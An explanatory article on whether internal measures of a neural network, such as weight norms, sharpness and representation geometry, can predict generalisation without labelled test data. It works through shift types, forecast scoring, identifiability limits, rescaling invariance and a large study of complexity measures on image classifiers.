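# Can internal statistics of a neural network replace labelled test sets in judging how well it generalises?

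## Two ways to judge whether a network generalises

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. A classifier that sorts photographs of animals, however, is useful only if it also correctly sorts photographs it was not trained on. Generalisation is how well a trained network does on such new examples. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, treat accurate prediction on new data as central to the word's meaning in statistical machine learning.

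Researchers usually measure generalisation by counting how many examples a network gets right on a test set, a collection of examples with known correct answers (labels). This is called extrinsic evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation predicts that score from an internal measure, a number computed from the network's weights or from the signals that an input sets off inside it. This approach is attractive because labels are expensive and sometimes unavailable for the data that matter.

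### Source data, target data and three kinds of shift

The simplest test set comes from the same pool as the training examples. A developer with 60,000 labelled photographs might train on a random 50,000 and hold out the other 10,000. The whole pool is the source data, and accuracy on the held-out part is source accuracy. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 99% on its training photographs and 93% on the held-out ones has a gap of six points. A network with 70% and 68% has a gap of only two points, but it is much less accurate. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), who select image classifiers by their gap in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, warn that the network with the smallest gap can have lower accuracy on both source and target data.

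A random split makes the held-out photographs resemble the training ones. The main mathematical theories of generalisation assume this resemblance, and Ilievski and colleagues note that no general guarantees exist without it. In practice, it is often missing. Target data are the data on which one wants to know the network's performance, and a distribution shift is a difference between source and target data. (Much of the literature calls source data "in-distribution" and target data "out-of-distribution".) Distribution shift covers very different situations, three of which matter for the evidence on internal measures.

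Corrupting images lowers their quality but doesn't change their classes, so a trained network can be tested on them without modification. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has a companion test set called CIFAR-10-C, with corruptions such as noise, altered brightness and coarser pixels.

Testing on new classes takes an extra step, because a network with ten outputs cannot name the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed it the new images, and train a new linear classifier, with labels, on the signals from near its end. The target score is the probe's accuracy on further images of the new classes. It measures what the network has extracted from the images, not the network's own final decisions.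 The kind of shift matters because, in their experiments, source accuracy was the best predictor of the score on corrupted images but a weak predictor of the score on new classes.

For language models, the shift is in the prompt, the text the model receives. A model may answer a question correctly when it is worded one way and wrongly when it is worded another. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) study shifted inputs in symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. They predict whether a single output will be correct, whereas the forecasts for image classifiers are of a whole network's accuracy.

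### Representations and how they spread

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the list a layer produces for one input is that layer's representation of the input. One can think of it as a point in a space with one axis per activation. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the penultimate (second-to-last) layer produces 2,048 activations per image. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these for each class, and the class with the largest sum is the answer. Whatever separates cats from dogs must therefore already be present in the penultimate representation, in a form that a weighted sum can detect, which is why Chou and colleagues take their measurements there.

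A thousand images give a cloud of a thousand points, and many internal measures describe the shape of this cloud, usually through its covariance matrix. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries measure how much each pair of activations varies together. The eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's principal directions, from the direction with the most spread to the one with the least.

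Suppose a network represents four images with two activations, giving the points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Each activation has mean zero and variance (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5, and their covariance is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The covariance matrix, with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), has eigenvalues 8 and 2, so 80% of the variance lies along the diagonal where the two activations are equal. Another network might place the same images at (3, 1), (−1, 3), (−3, −1) and (1, −3). Each variance is again 5, but the covariance is 0 and both eigenvalues are 5, so the variance is the same in every direction. A third network, which places them at (3, 3), (1, 1), (−3, −3) and (−1, −1), also has variances of 5, but its eigenvalues are 10 and 0. All its points lie on one line because its second activation repeats its first. Examining each activation separately would not reveal the difference between these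 networks.

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) describes the same contrast in real networks with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The variance is spread over many directions when the list of eigenvalues is flat, and mostly confined to a few when it is steep. In the extreme steep case, the representation has collapsed. One way to get a single number from the list is to divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest, which gives 1.25, 2 and 1 for the three small networks above. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether a flat or a steep list is better for generalisation, and researchers have proposed some measures that give higher scores to flat lists and others that give higher scores to steep ones.

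### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, introduced the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for methods of detecting overfitting, in which a model's fit to its training examples does not carry over to new ones. Intrinsic methods use only the model and its training data. Extrinsic methods include held-out accuracy and any bound that depends on the size of the family from which training selected the model, because the size of that family cannot be determined from the finished model. Their motivating case is a buyer who gets a model from an untrusted supplier when all the existing data are public. The model might be a lookup table of those data, and a buyer who can only query it on them is unlikely to discover this.

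In natural language processing, "intrinsic" has an older meaning. An intrinsic evaluation scores a component by itself, outside the application it serves. For example, a parser is scored against sentence diagrams that linguists drew by hand, rather than by whether it improves a translation system. *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (2012) describes matching such gold-standard annotations as the dominant intrinsic approach, and objects that it assumes experts have already found the best representation. Because this approach needs labels, it counts as extrinsic in the vocabulary of neural-network generalisation.

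*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation under distribution shift by what target data is available. Researchers can test performance if they have labelled target data, and can try to predict it if the data is unlabelled. If they have no target data, they are left with what the survey calls "intrinsic property characterization". This category includes flatness, which is how little the network's error on its training data rises when its weights are changed slightly. It also includes the worst average error on any sizeable subgroup of the training population, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

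From here on, intrinsic evaluation means judging a network from its weights or activations, without labels for the target data. It may use labels for the source data. It may also use unlabelled target inputs, which Chatterjee and Mishchenko's definition excludes and which Yu and colleagues classify under prediction. Statistics of a network's confidence also count, because its outputs are the activations of its last layer.

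### Four levels of information

Two internal measures can require very different information to compute, and it is hardly fair to compare them without accounting for this. Nakai and colleagues speak of an "information budget". The scale below has four levels, each including the ones above it. It splits the survey's "no test data" category in two, because someone who has downloaded only the weights cannot compute a measure that needs the training set.

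| Information | Example of a number one could compute |
|---|---|
| Weights only | The size of the weights in each layer |
| Source data | The spread of the representations of the training images; source accuracy |
| Unlabelled target data | The network's average confidence on the new inputs |
| Labelled target data | Accuracy on the new inputs, directly or through a linear probe |

The largest step is to unlabelled target data. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) explicitly contrasts its own statistics of an unlabelled test set with earlier measures that used only the training set and the model's parameters. A number computed only from the weights or the source data stays the same whatever the target is. Source accuracy is one such number, and it is the baseline an internal measure has to beat, since anyone with labelled source data can compute it with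 little extra work.

Many internal measures have their own units, such as a number of dimensions. To turn one into a predicted accuracy, researchers have to fit a line through other networks whose target accuracies are already known. The forecast therefore depends on target labels, though not on labels used to score the network being judged. Checking the forecast afterwards always requires target labels too, but that does not count against the measure.

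### How good is a forecast?

Here are five invented networks, with their true accuracy on some target data and the accuracy that two invented measures, X and Y, predict (all in per cent).

| Network | True accuracy | Forecast from X | Forecast from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 77 |
| B | 62 | 72 | 61 |
| C | 60 | 64 | 63 |
| D | 58 | 60 | 66 |
| E | 55 | 54 | 67 |

The most common score is rank correlation, which measures the agreement between two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of networks that the forecast orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. X orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and reverses only A and B, so its tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Y orders correctly only the four pairs that include A, so its tau is −0.2. Spearman's rho uses the difference *d* between each network's two ranks.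 For *n* networks without ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), which gives 0.9 for X and 0 for Y. A measure with a reliable correlation of −0.9 is as useful as one with 0.9, provided that one knows the direction beforehand.

Prediction error is the average distance between forecast and truth. It matters to someone who has a single network and is deciding whether it is good enough to use. The five errors are 10, 10, 4, 2 and 1 points for X and 3, 1, 3, 8 and 12 points for Y, so both have a prediction error of 5.4 points.

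Someone choosing a network will care about regret, which is the accuracy of the best network available minus the accuracy of the one chosen. Choosing by X means taking B, for a regret of 18 points. Normalised regret divides this by the difference in accuracy between the best and worst networks, here 25 points, so that 0 is the best possible pick and 1 the worst. X gets 0.72. Picking at random would give 0.68 on average, so X does slightly worse than chance despite its excellent correlation. Choosing by Y means taking A, for a regret of 0.

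Rank correlation counts every pair equally. The one pair that X gets wrong is 18 points apart, but that mistake lowers X's correlation only as much as misordering C and D, which are two points apart, would. In *Which Model to Transfer?*, Renggli, Pinto and colleagues (2020) argued from 46 image models and 19 tasks that regret is a better measure than correlation for choosing a model. However, regret depends on a single pick, and a random guess would also choose A one time in five, so Y's perfect result means little until it recurs across many sets of networks.

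The conflict also occurs with real models. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, compared six methods for choosing among 43 vision-language models, which match images with text. The methods use descriptions of the task and the models' results on other tasks. In head-to-head comparisons over 22 target tasks, the method that better ordered the top five models led to the worse pick 43% of the time. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues designed two of the six methods to aim directly at low regret, which must account for part of the discrepancy. Even so, ranking and choice disagreed far more often than one would expect if a good ranking guaranteed a good choice.

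It therefore helps when a paper gives both figures. *NEX* (2026), which ranks variants of language models by a label-free score computed from their neurons, reports a mean Pearson correlation of 0.778 with accuracy and a mean regret of 2.67 percentage points. (Pearson correlation measures closeness to a straight line rather than agreement in order.) Whether 2.67 points is a small loss depends on how far apart the variants are in accuracy, which is why regret is normalised.

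But a single very poor network can make normalised regret misleadingly low. If a sixth network, F, has an accuracy of 10% and X correctly ranks it last, picking B still loses 18 points of accuracy, but the range grows from 25 to 70 points and normalised regret drops from 0.72 to 0.26. Kwon and colleagues propose measuring the range from the lowest accuracy that is not an outlier by the usual box-plot rule, which excludes values more than one and a half times the interquartile range below the first quartile. This excludes F, so the range starts at E again and normalised regret returns to 0.72.

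## Why look inside a network, and what that cannot settle

The most common argument for internal measures is that labelling data is expensive. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes fresh labels for target data as prohibitively expensive, especially when those data keep changing. Money does not help when the data do not exist yet. A hospital that will replace its scanners next year has no images from the new ones, and Yu and colleagues note that developers are unlikely to have data in advance from the conditions in which their models will be used.

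Public test sets also lose their value once their questions enter training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave language models a few solved examples and one question from a test set, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test set, with correct answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Its average score over 20 test sets was 85.2%, the highest of four models. Marking every reproduced item as wrong lowered that average to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This penalty is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the items without having seen them, but the original ranking is hard to trust.

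The problem affects more than one developer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 programming tasks. The models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of some tasks.

Leaked test questions cannot directly inflate a measure that doesn't use them. But if researchers validate the measure against contaminated test scores, a correlation may mean that it tracks memorised answers rather than generalisation.

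### Equal scores, different networks

Networks that score equally on a clean test set can still behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They changed only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. Accuracy on the original test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the 50 networks. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread depended on the type of corruption and was much smaller for altered brightness (0.3 points). Accuracy on the original images did not reliably indicate which networks would do well on the corrupted ones.

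D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many networks solve the source task equally well, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The 50 networks have different weights, so an internal measure could in principle pick out those that stay accurate on pixelated images. But D'Amour and colleagues did not show that any measure does this. They told the networks apart by testing them on labelled corrupted images, which works if one knows what corruption to expect.

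Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for looking inside a network in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. In their example, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must choose a grammatical gender, and it chooses the masculine. A test set would count this acceptable translation as correct, but the model may have learned to treat doctors as men. Suppose one neuron drives the choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men, the neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender, and only sentences that separate the two would show which.

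For this reason, Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before they count as evaluation. They judge that none of four common families of interpretability methods yet meets all three standards. A single-number measure has an advantage because it forecasts a score that someone can check. Experiments are needed to show whether the forecast holds for new networks and new data.

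### What a labelled test measures

A labelled test set directly measures a network's accuracy on the target data, with an error of known size. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn target items right. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095. About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the result is 90%, plus or minus 1.9 points. With 100 items the margin would be 5.9 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.6. The calculation assumes only that the items are random draws from the target data, and nothing about the network or the shift. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to tests of language models.

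Even a small labelled test set is a demanding standard for internal measures. If a network's true accuracy is 60%, an estimate from 50 labelled items is off by about 5.5 points on average. An internal measure with an average error of 5.4 points, like the invented measures X and Y, is about as accurate as testing on those 50 items.

The margin covers only sampling error, and labels can also be wrong. Software engineers working for OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 programming tasks, chosen because a model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole set is flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

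The margin also applies only to the population that the items came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what has to be true before anyone can carry a benchmark score further. Three conditions allow the score to stand for accuracy on new data of the same kind:

- The test items are independent of the model, which rules out training on them.
- They are independent random draws from one distribution.
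- There are enough of them.

Using a benchmark score to predict performance on other benchmarks requires evidence that performance is stable across related tasks and data, and that the score is informative about other ways of scoring. A claim about a general ability, such as image classification, also requires that the benchmark capture the essentials of that ability, that its data adequately represent the classes, and that its scoring rule reflect success.

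ImageNet meets these conditions only in part. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. When the target data differ from the source data, both a source score and an internal measure therefore need an assumption to carry over to the target, whereas labels for the target data need no such assumption.

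### One network, two labellings

No improvement in internal measures can remove that need. Suppose a network reads a company's incoming emails and forwards each one to a department. Next month 1,000 emails arrive. The network sends all 500 emails about refunds to Sales and forwards 400 of the others correctly. If Sales handles refunds, the network's accuracy is 90%. If the company has moved refunds to Billing, the same network reading the same emails is only 40% accurate.

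Any internal measure has the same value in both cases, because the weights, training data, training labels and source accuracy are the same, and so are the new emails and the activations and confidence they produce. Any accuracy forecast based on that measure must therefore be wrong in at least one case. A forecast of 90% is 50 points too high if refunds have moved, and the most cautious forecast, 65%, is 25 points off either way. Labelling 20 random emails would almost certainly show which case holds, since one would expect 18 correct answers in the first and 8 in the second.

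Fitting a line through other networks with known accuracies does not avoid this problem. If those accuracies come from labelled emails of the same month, one can use the labels to score the new network directly. If they come from earlier months, the forecast assumes that the relation between the measure and accuracy has not changed. Garg and colleagues warn that such relations can vary substantially between kinds of shift.

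They also state the limit formally. Suppose we know perfectly the joint distribution *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*) of inputs *x* and labels *y* in the source data, and the distribution *p*ₜ(*x*) of target inputs. According to their Proposition 1, we can then determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given a target input.

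In one direction, if only one candidate for *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) remains, we can calculate the accuracy from it. For the other direction, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two different candidates remain. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first candidate makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first candidate than under the second, and the available data give no reason to prefer either candidate.

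The proposition concerns guarantees that must hold for every classifier. The accuracy of a particular network may be identifiable anyway, for example if two labellings disagree about which emails it gets wrong but not about how many. Still, anyone who could identify *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) would also know the best possible classifier for the target data, so Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding that best classifier.

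### Assumptions that remove the problem

An assumption about how labels depend on inputs can rule out all labellings but one. Garg and colleagues discuss two such assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same label probabilities, and every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same.

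Suppose a classifier calls a patient sick if the patient coughs. Of 1,000 source patients, 500 are sick and 500 are healthy, and 450 of the sick and 150 of the healthy cough. The classifier is right about the 450 sick patients who cough and the 350 healthy patients who don't, so its accuracy is 80%. At a new clinic, 750 of 1,000 patients cough, and nobody knows who is sick.

If this is covariate shift, patients with a cough are as likely to be sick as in the source data, and so are patients without one. In the source data, 75% of patients who cough are sick (450 of 600) and 87.5% of those who don't are healthy (350 of 400), so the classifier's accuracy at the clinic is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 87.5%, or about 78%. If it is label shift, 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy cough, as before. There can then be 750 coughing patients only if 750 are sick, and the accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70%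 = 85%.

So accuracy falls under one assumption and rises under the other, and the clinic's unlabelled records fit both. Garg and colleagues show as a corollary that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

The shifts that researchers use to test internal measures often satisfy neither assumption. Corruptions such as blur leave an image's label unchanged, but if no source image is blurred, researchers cannot calculate the network's error on blurred images from the source data. Methods that use unlabelled target data then need some further assumption, for example that the network's confidence still indicates whether it is correct. New classes break both assumptions outright, since the source data contain no examples of them.

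An internal measure can still forecast generalisation well while the way inputs are labelled stays stable. Companies reorganise only occasionally, and what counts as a cat changes slowly if at all. But the measure's value stays the same when only the labels change, so someone has to check it against labels from time to time.

### Ranking instead of certifying

Defenders of internal measures can reply that many users only need to choose between networks. If a shift in the data lowers every network's accuracy by about ten points, the forecasts of accuracy will be wrong but the ranking will be right. Evidence from ImageNet supports this. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that absolute scores often drop sharply on related image-classification benchmarks while the ranking of models largely holds, and they consider conclusions about rankings much better supported than conclusions about absolute scores.

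Ranking still requires an assumption about labels, though a weaker one. Suppose that a second network sends refunds to Billing and otherwise makes the same choices as the first. Their ranking reverses when the company reorganises. But labels can separate two networks only on inputs where their answers differ. If the networks disagree on 5% of inputs, their accuracies cannot differ by more than 5 percentage points under any labelling, and one can measure disagreement without labels. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet test images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings, they disagreed on 51%, so their accuracies could differ by far more.

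Rankings are also less dependable among networks of similar quality. The rankings that held on the rebuilt ImageNet included models of very different accuracy, from AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, to its much more accurate successors. Among the 50 near-equal networks, the ranking on source data did not predict the ranking on corrupted images. Where rankings do carry over, source accuracy already provides them, so an internal measure has less to add.

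### Rescaling a network without changing it

In the email example, accuracy changes while every internal measure stays the same. The reverse can also happen. Many networks pass each weighted sum through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply all the weights leading into a layer of ReLUs by 10, along with any constants added to the sums, every activation in that layer becomes ten times as large. If we then divide the weights leading out of the layer by 10, the next layer receives the same values as before. The network's output is unchanged for every input, so its accuracy is unchanged on any data.

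A network with two weights can show how rescaling affects internal measures. The network 3 × max(0, 2*x*) outputs 6*x* when *x* is positive. Rescaling it to 0.3 × max(0, 20*x*) leaves its outputs unchanged but raises the sum of the squared weights from 2² + 3² = 13 to 20² + 0.3² = 400.09.

Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, changes as well. Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with the correct answer 6, which both networks get exactly right. Adding 0.1 to the outer weight changes the first network's answer to 6.2 and the second's to 8. The usual measure of raw sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights. If the error is half the squared difference from the correct answer, this eigenvalue is the sum of the squared weights, so it also rises from 13 to 400.09.

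Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that such rescaling can make any nonzero curvature arbitrarily large. Flatter networks therefore do not always generalise better, if flatness means low raw curvature. Flatness could still correlate with generalisation among networks produced by ordinary training, since training does not rescale layers at random. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, found that the plain size of the weights can still be informative when the training procedure keeps weights small. They also note that many popular measures correlate only weakly with generalisation in large experiments.

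Several measures escape the problem, and the two-weight network makes it easy to see why.

| Measure | How it works | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm (squared) | Adds up the squared weights | 13 | 400.09 |
| Raw sharpness | Takes the largest curvature of the error | 13 | 400.09 |
| Path norm | Multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, then combines the routes | 6 | 6 |
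| Spectral norm product | Multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input | 6 | 6 |
| Adaptive sharpness | Changes each weight in proportion to its size | 72 | 72 |
| Function norm | Measures the size of the outputs on fixed inputs (here *x* = 1) | 6 | 6 |

Cheng and colleagues caution that rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. The spectral norm product, for instance, stays the same when whole layers are rescaled but can change when single units within a layer are. Of the measures in the table, only the function norm is unaffected by every such change, because it depends only on outputs.

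*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a kind of sharpness that is exactly invariant to rescaling in theory, but the estimate used in its experiments still shifts somewhat under rescaling. Invariance is also not enough to make a measure useful, as *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out, since even the number of layers in a network is invariant.

### The same problem for representations

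Statistics of activations have the same weakness. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that scaling single ReLU units up or down, and their outgoing weights by the inverse factor, can put a ranking of units by variance in any order. The same rescaling can change the shape of the whole cloud of points. For example, if a representation has two activations, each with variance 5 and no covariance between them, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest is 2, the maximum, because the variance is spread evenly. Multiplying the first activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the variances to 500 and 5, and the ratio falls to 1.01. The representation then looks almost collapsed, although the network's outputs are unchanged.

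Another change of this kind is to rotate the axes of a language model's representations and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. Rotation does not change the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, but it can change statistics that depend on more than the eigenvalues. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examined parallel analysis, a method for counting the important directions in a cloud of points. The method shuffles the values of each activation separately, which breaks the correlations between activations, and counts how many of the largest original eigenvalues exceed those of the shuffled data.

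The covariance matrix of the points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3) has eigenvalues 8 and 2. Each activation has variance 5, and shuffling removes the covariance on average, so the shuffled eigenvalues are both about 5. Only the 8 stands out above these, so the count is one. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives activations with variances 8 and 2 and no covariance. Shuffling then leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, apart from chance fluctuations, so none stands out and the count is zero. In a control experiment on real language models, Karasan found that the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts although the eigenvalues stayed exactly the same.

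Karasan's criterion is that a statistic meant to describe a model's function should have the same value for every set of weights that computes that function. This seems right for generalisation, since two networks with identical outputs generalise equally well to any data. But it also weakens the case for looking inside, because someone with enough inputs and computing time could in principle work out a measure that fully satisfies the criterion from the network's outputs alone. The practical case for internal measures must then be that weights and activations let us learn, with fewer inputs or less computing time, how the network will respond to inputs nobody has tried.

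## Forty complexity measures tested on image classifiers

Only experiments can show whether measures computed from a network's weights and activations can replace a labelled test set. In early experiments, researchers usually tested the measure they proposed on a few networks, often on toy problems. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared about 40 measures on them. They call these complexity measures because lower complexity should go with a smaller generalisation gap.

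The classifiers sorted either photographs from CIFAR-10 or digits from SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The test images came from the same pool as the training images, so there was no distribution shift, and the test labels were available to measure generalisation directly. Jiang and colleagues wanted to explain generalisation, not replace labels, but their experiment still shows how well the measures predict generalisation in the easiest case.

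### The networks

The main experiment used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues tried three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Depth and width determine the size of the network. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, the batch size is the number of images used to compute each step, and the optimiser is the rule that computes the step. Dropout switches off random activations during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

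Every network trained until its cross-entropy on the training images reached about 0.01. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so 0.01 corresponds to a *p* of about 99%. If the networks had instead trained for a fixed number of steps, some would have fitted the training images better than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. Since nearly all the networks had a training accuracy above 99%, their gap was almost the same as their test error.

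### Margin, path norm, sharpness and PAC-Bayes

The margin of an image is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. If a photograph of a cat gets 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, its margin is 3. The network's margin γ is the 10th percentile of these margins over the training images, and the complexity measure is 1/γ². A network with large margins scores the correct class well above the others on most of its training images, so it should classify similar images more reliably.

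The path norm is the sum, over all routes through the network, of the squared product of the weights along each route. One can compute it by squaring every weight, feeding in an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs. A network with two routes, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 1 and 4, has a path norm of 6² + 4² = 52. Some papers take the square root, here about 7.2.

Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights make the network misclassify its training images. Let α be the largest number for which changing each weight by up to α, in any combination, keeps the training error at or below 10%. The measure is 1/α². In the magnitude-aware version, each weight *w* may change by up to α′|*w*| plus a small constant, so larger weights may change more, and the measure is 1/α′². Checking every possible change is impossible, so Jiang and colleagues searched for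 a damaging one by gradient ascent on the loss.

The PAC-Bayes measure replaces the worst change with random noise. It comes from a theorem about two probability distributions over weights: *P*, which one must choose before seeing the training data, and *Q*, which may depend on them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *m* training examples,

average true error under *Q* ≤ average training error under *Q* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + log(*m*/δ)) / (2(*m* − 1))).

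KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* is from *P*. Suppose that *P* is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around zero and *Q* is the same noise around the trained weights **w**. Then KL is ‖**w**‖²/(2σ²), where ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Jiang and colleagues choose the largest σ that keeps the average training error at or below 10%, and their measure is

‖**w**‖²/(4σ²) + log(*m*/δ) + 10,

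where the 10 is the price of having searched through many values of σ. They set δ to 0.01. With 50,000 training images and ‖**w**‖² = 100, a network that tolerates noise of σ = 0.1 scores about 2,525. Dividing by *m* and taking the square root gives 0.22, so the true error of the noisy network can exceed its training error by at most 22 points. If the network tolerates only σ = 0.05, the score is about 10,025 and the margin of error grows to 45 points. For real networks, such bounds usually come out too high to say anything about the error itself, so Jiang and colleagues used the measures only to rank networks.

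### The granulated Kendall score

An ordinary rank correlation can make a complexity measure look better than it is. The example here uses four invented networks that differ in depth and learning rate.

| Network | Generalisation gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 20 | 9 |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 18 | 10 |
| Deep, low learning rate | 12 | 3 |
| Deep, high learning rate | 10 | 4 |

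The measure is correctly higher for both shallow networks than for both deep ones, so it orders four of the six pairs correctly. It gets the other two wrong, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The four correct pairs may reflect only depth, which changes both the measure and the generalisation gap. Any number that falls with depth would order those pairs correctly.

Jiang and colleagues therefore compare only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. In the example, when the learning rate is fixed and the depth varies, tau is 1 at both learning rates, so the average for depth, ψ, is 1. When the depth is fixed and the learning rate varies, tau is −1 at both depths, so ψ for the learning rate is −1. The granulated Kendall score Ψ is the average of ψ over all hyperparameters, which is 0 here.

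In the full experiment, each hyperparameter has 3⁶ = 729 groups of three networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, and Ψ is the average of seven ψ values. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have a tau of 0.362 on their networks but a Ψ of 0.11.

### Which measures did well

The table gives ψ for four of the seven hyperparameters, then tau over all networks, then Ψ. The spectral measure combines the margin, the size of the weights and the most that each layer can stretch its input. For comparison, the last row shows a measure that Jiang and colleagues made by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, to the true gap.

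| Measure | Depth | Learning rate | Dropout | Optimiser | Tau | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.39 | 0.14 | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
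| Number of weights | −0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral measure | −0.91 | −0.67 | −0.76 | −0.13 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap with noise | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Magnitude-aware sharpness had the highest Ψ, slightly above the noisy gap. But the noisy gap is easier to beat on Ψ, which compares networks that differ in one hyperparameter. Such networks often have similar gaps, so two points of noise easily reverse their order. Over all pairs, the noisy gap did much better than sharpness (0.71 against 0.48).

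The most surprising result was that networks with higher values of the spectral measure generalised better, even though the measure comes from a proven bound on test error. Reversing its sign would give a fairly good predictor, but would mean abandoning the theory that motivated it. The inverse margin alone correlates only weakly with generalisation, and Jiang and colleagues report the correlations with opposite signs in two tables, so the direction of the relationship is unclear.

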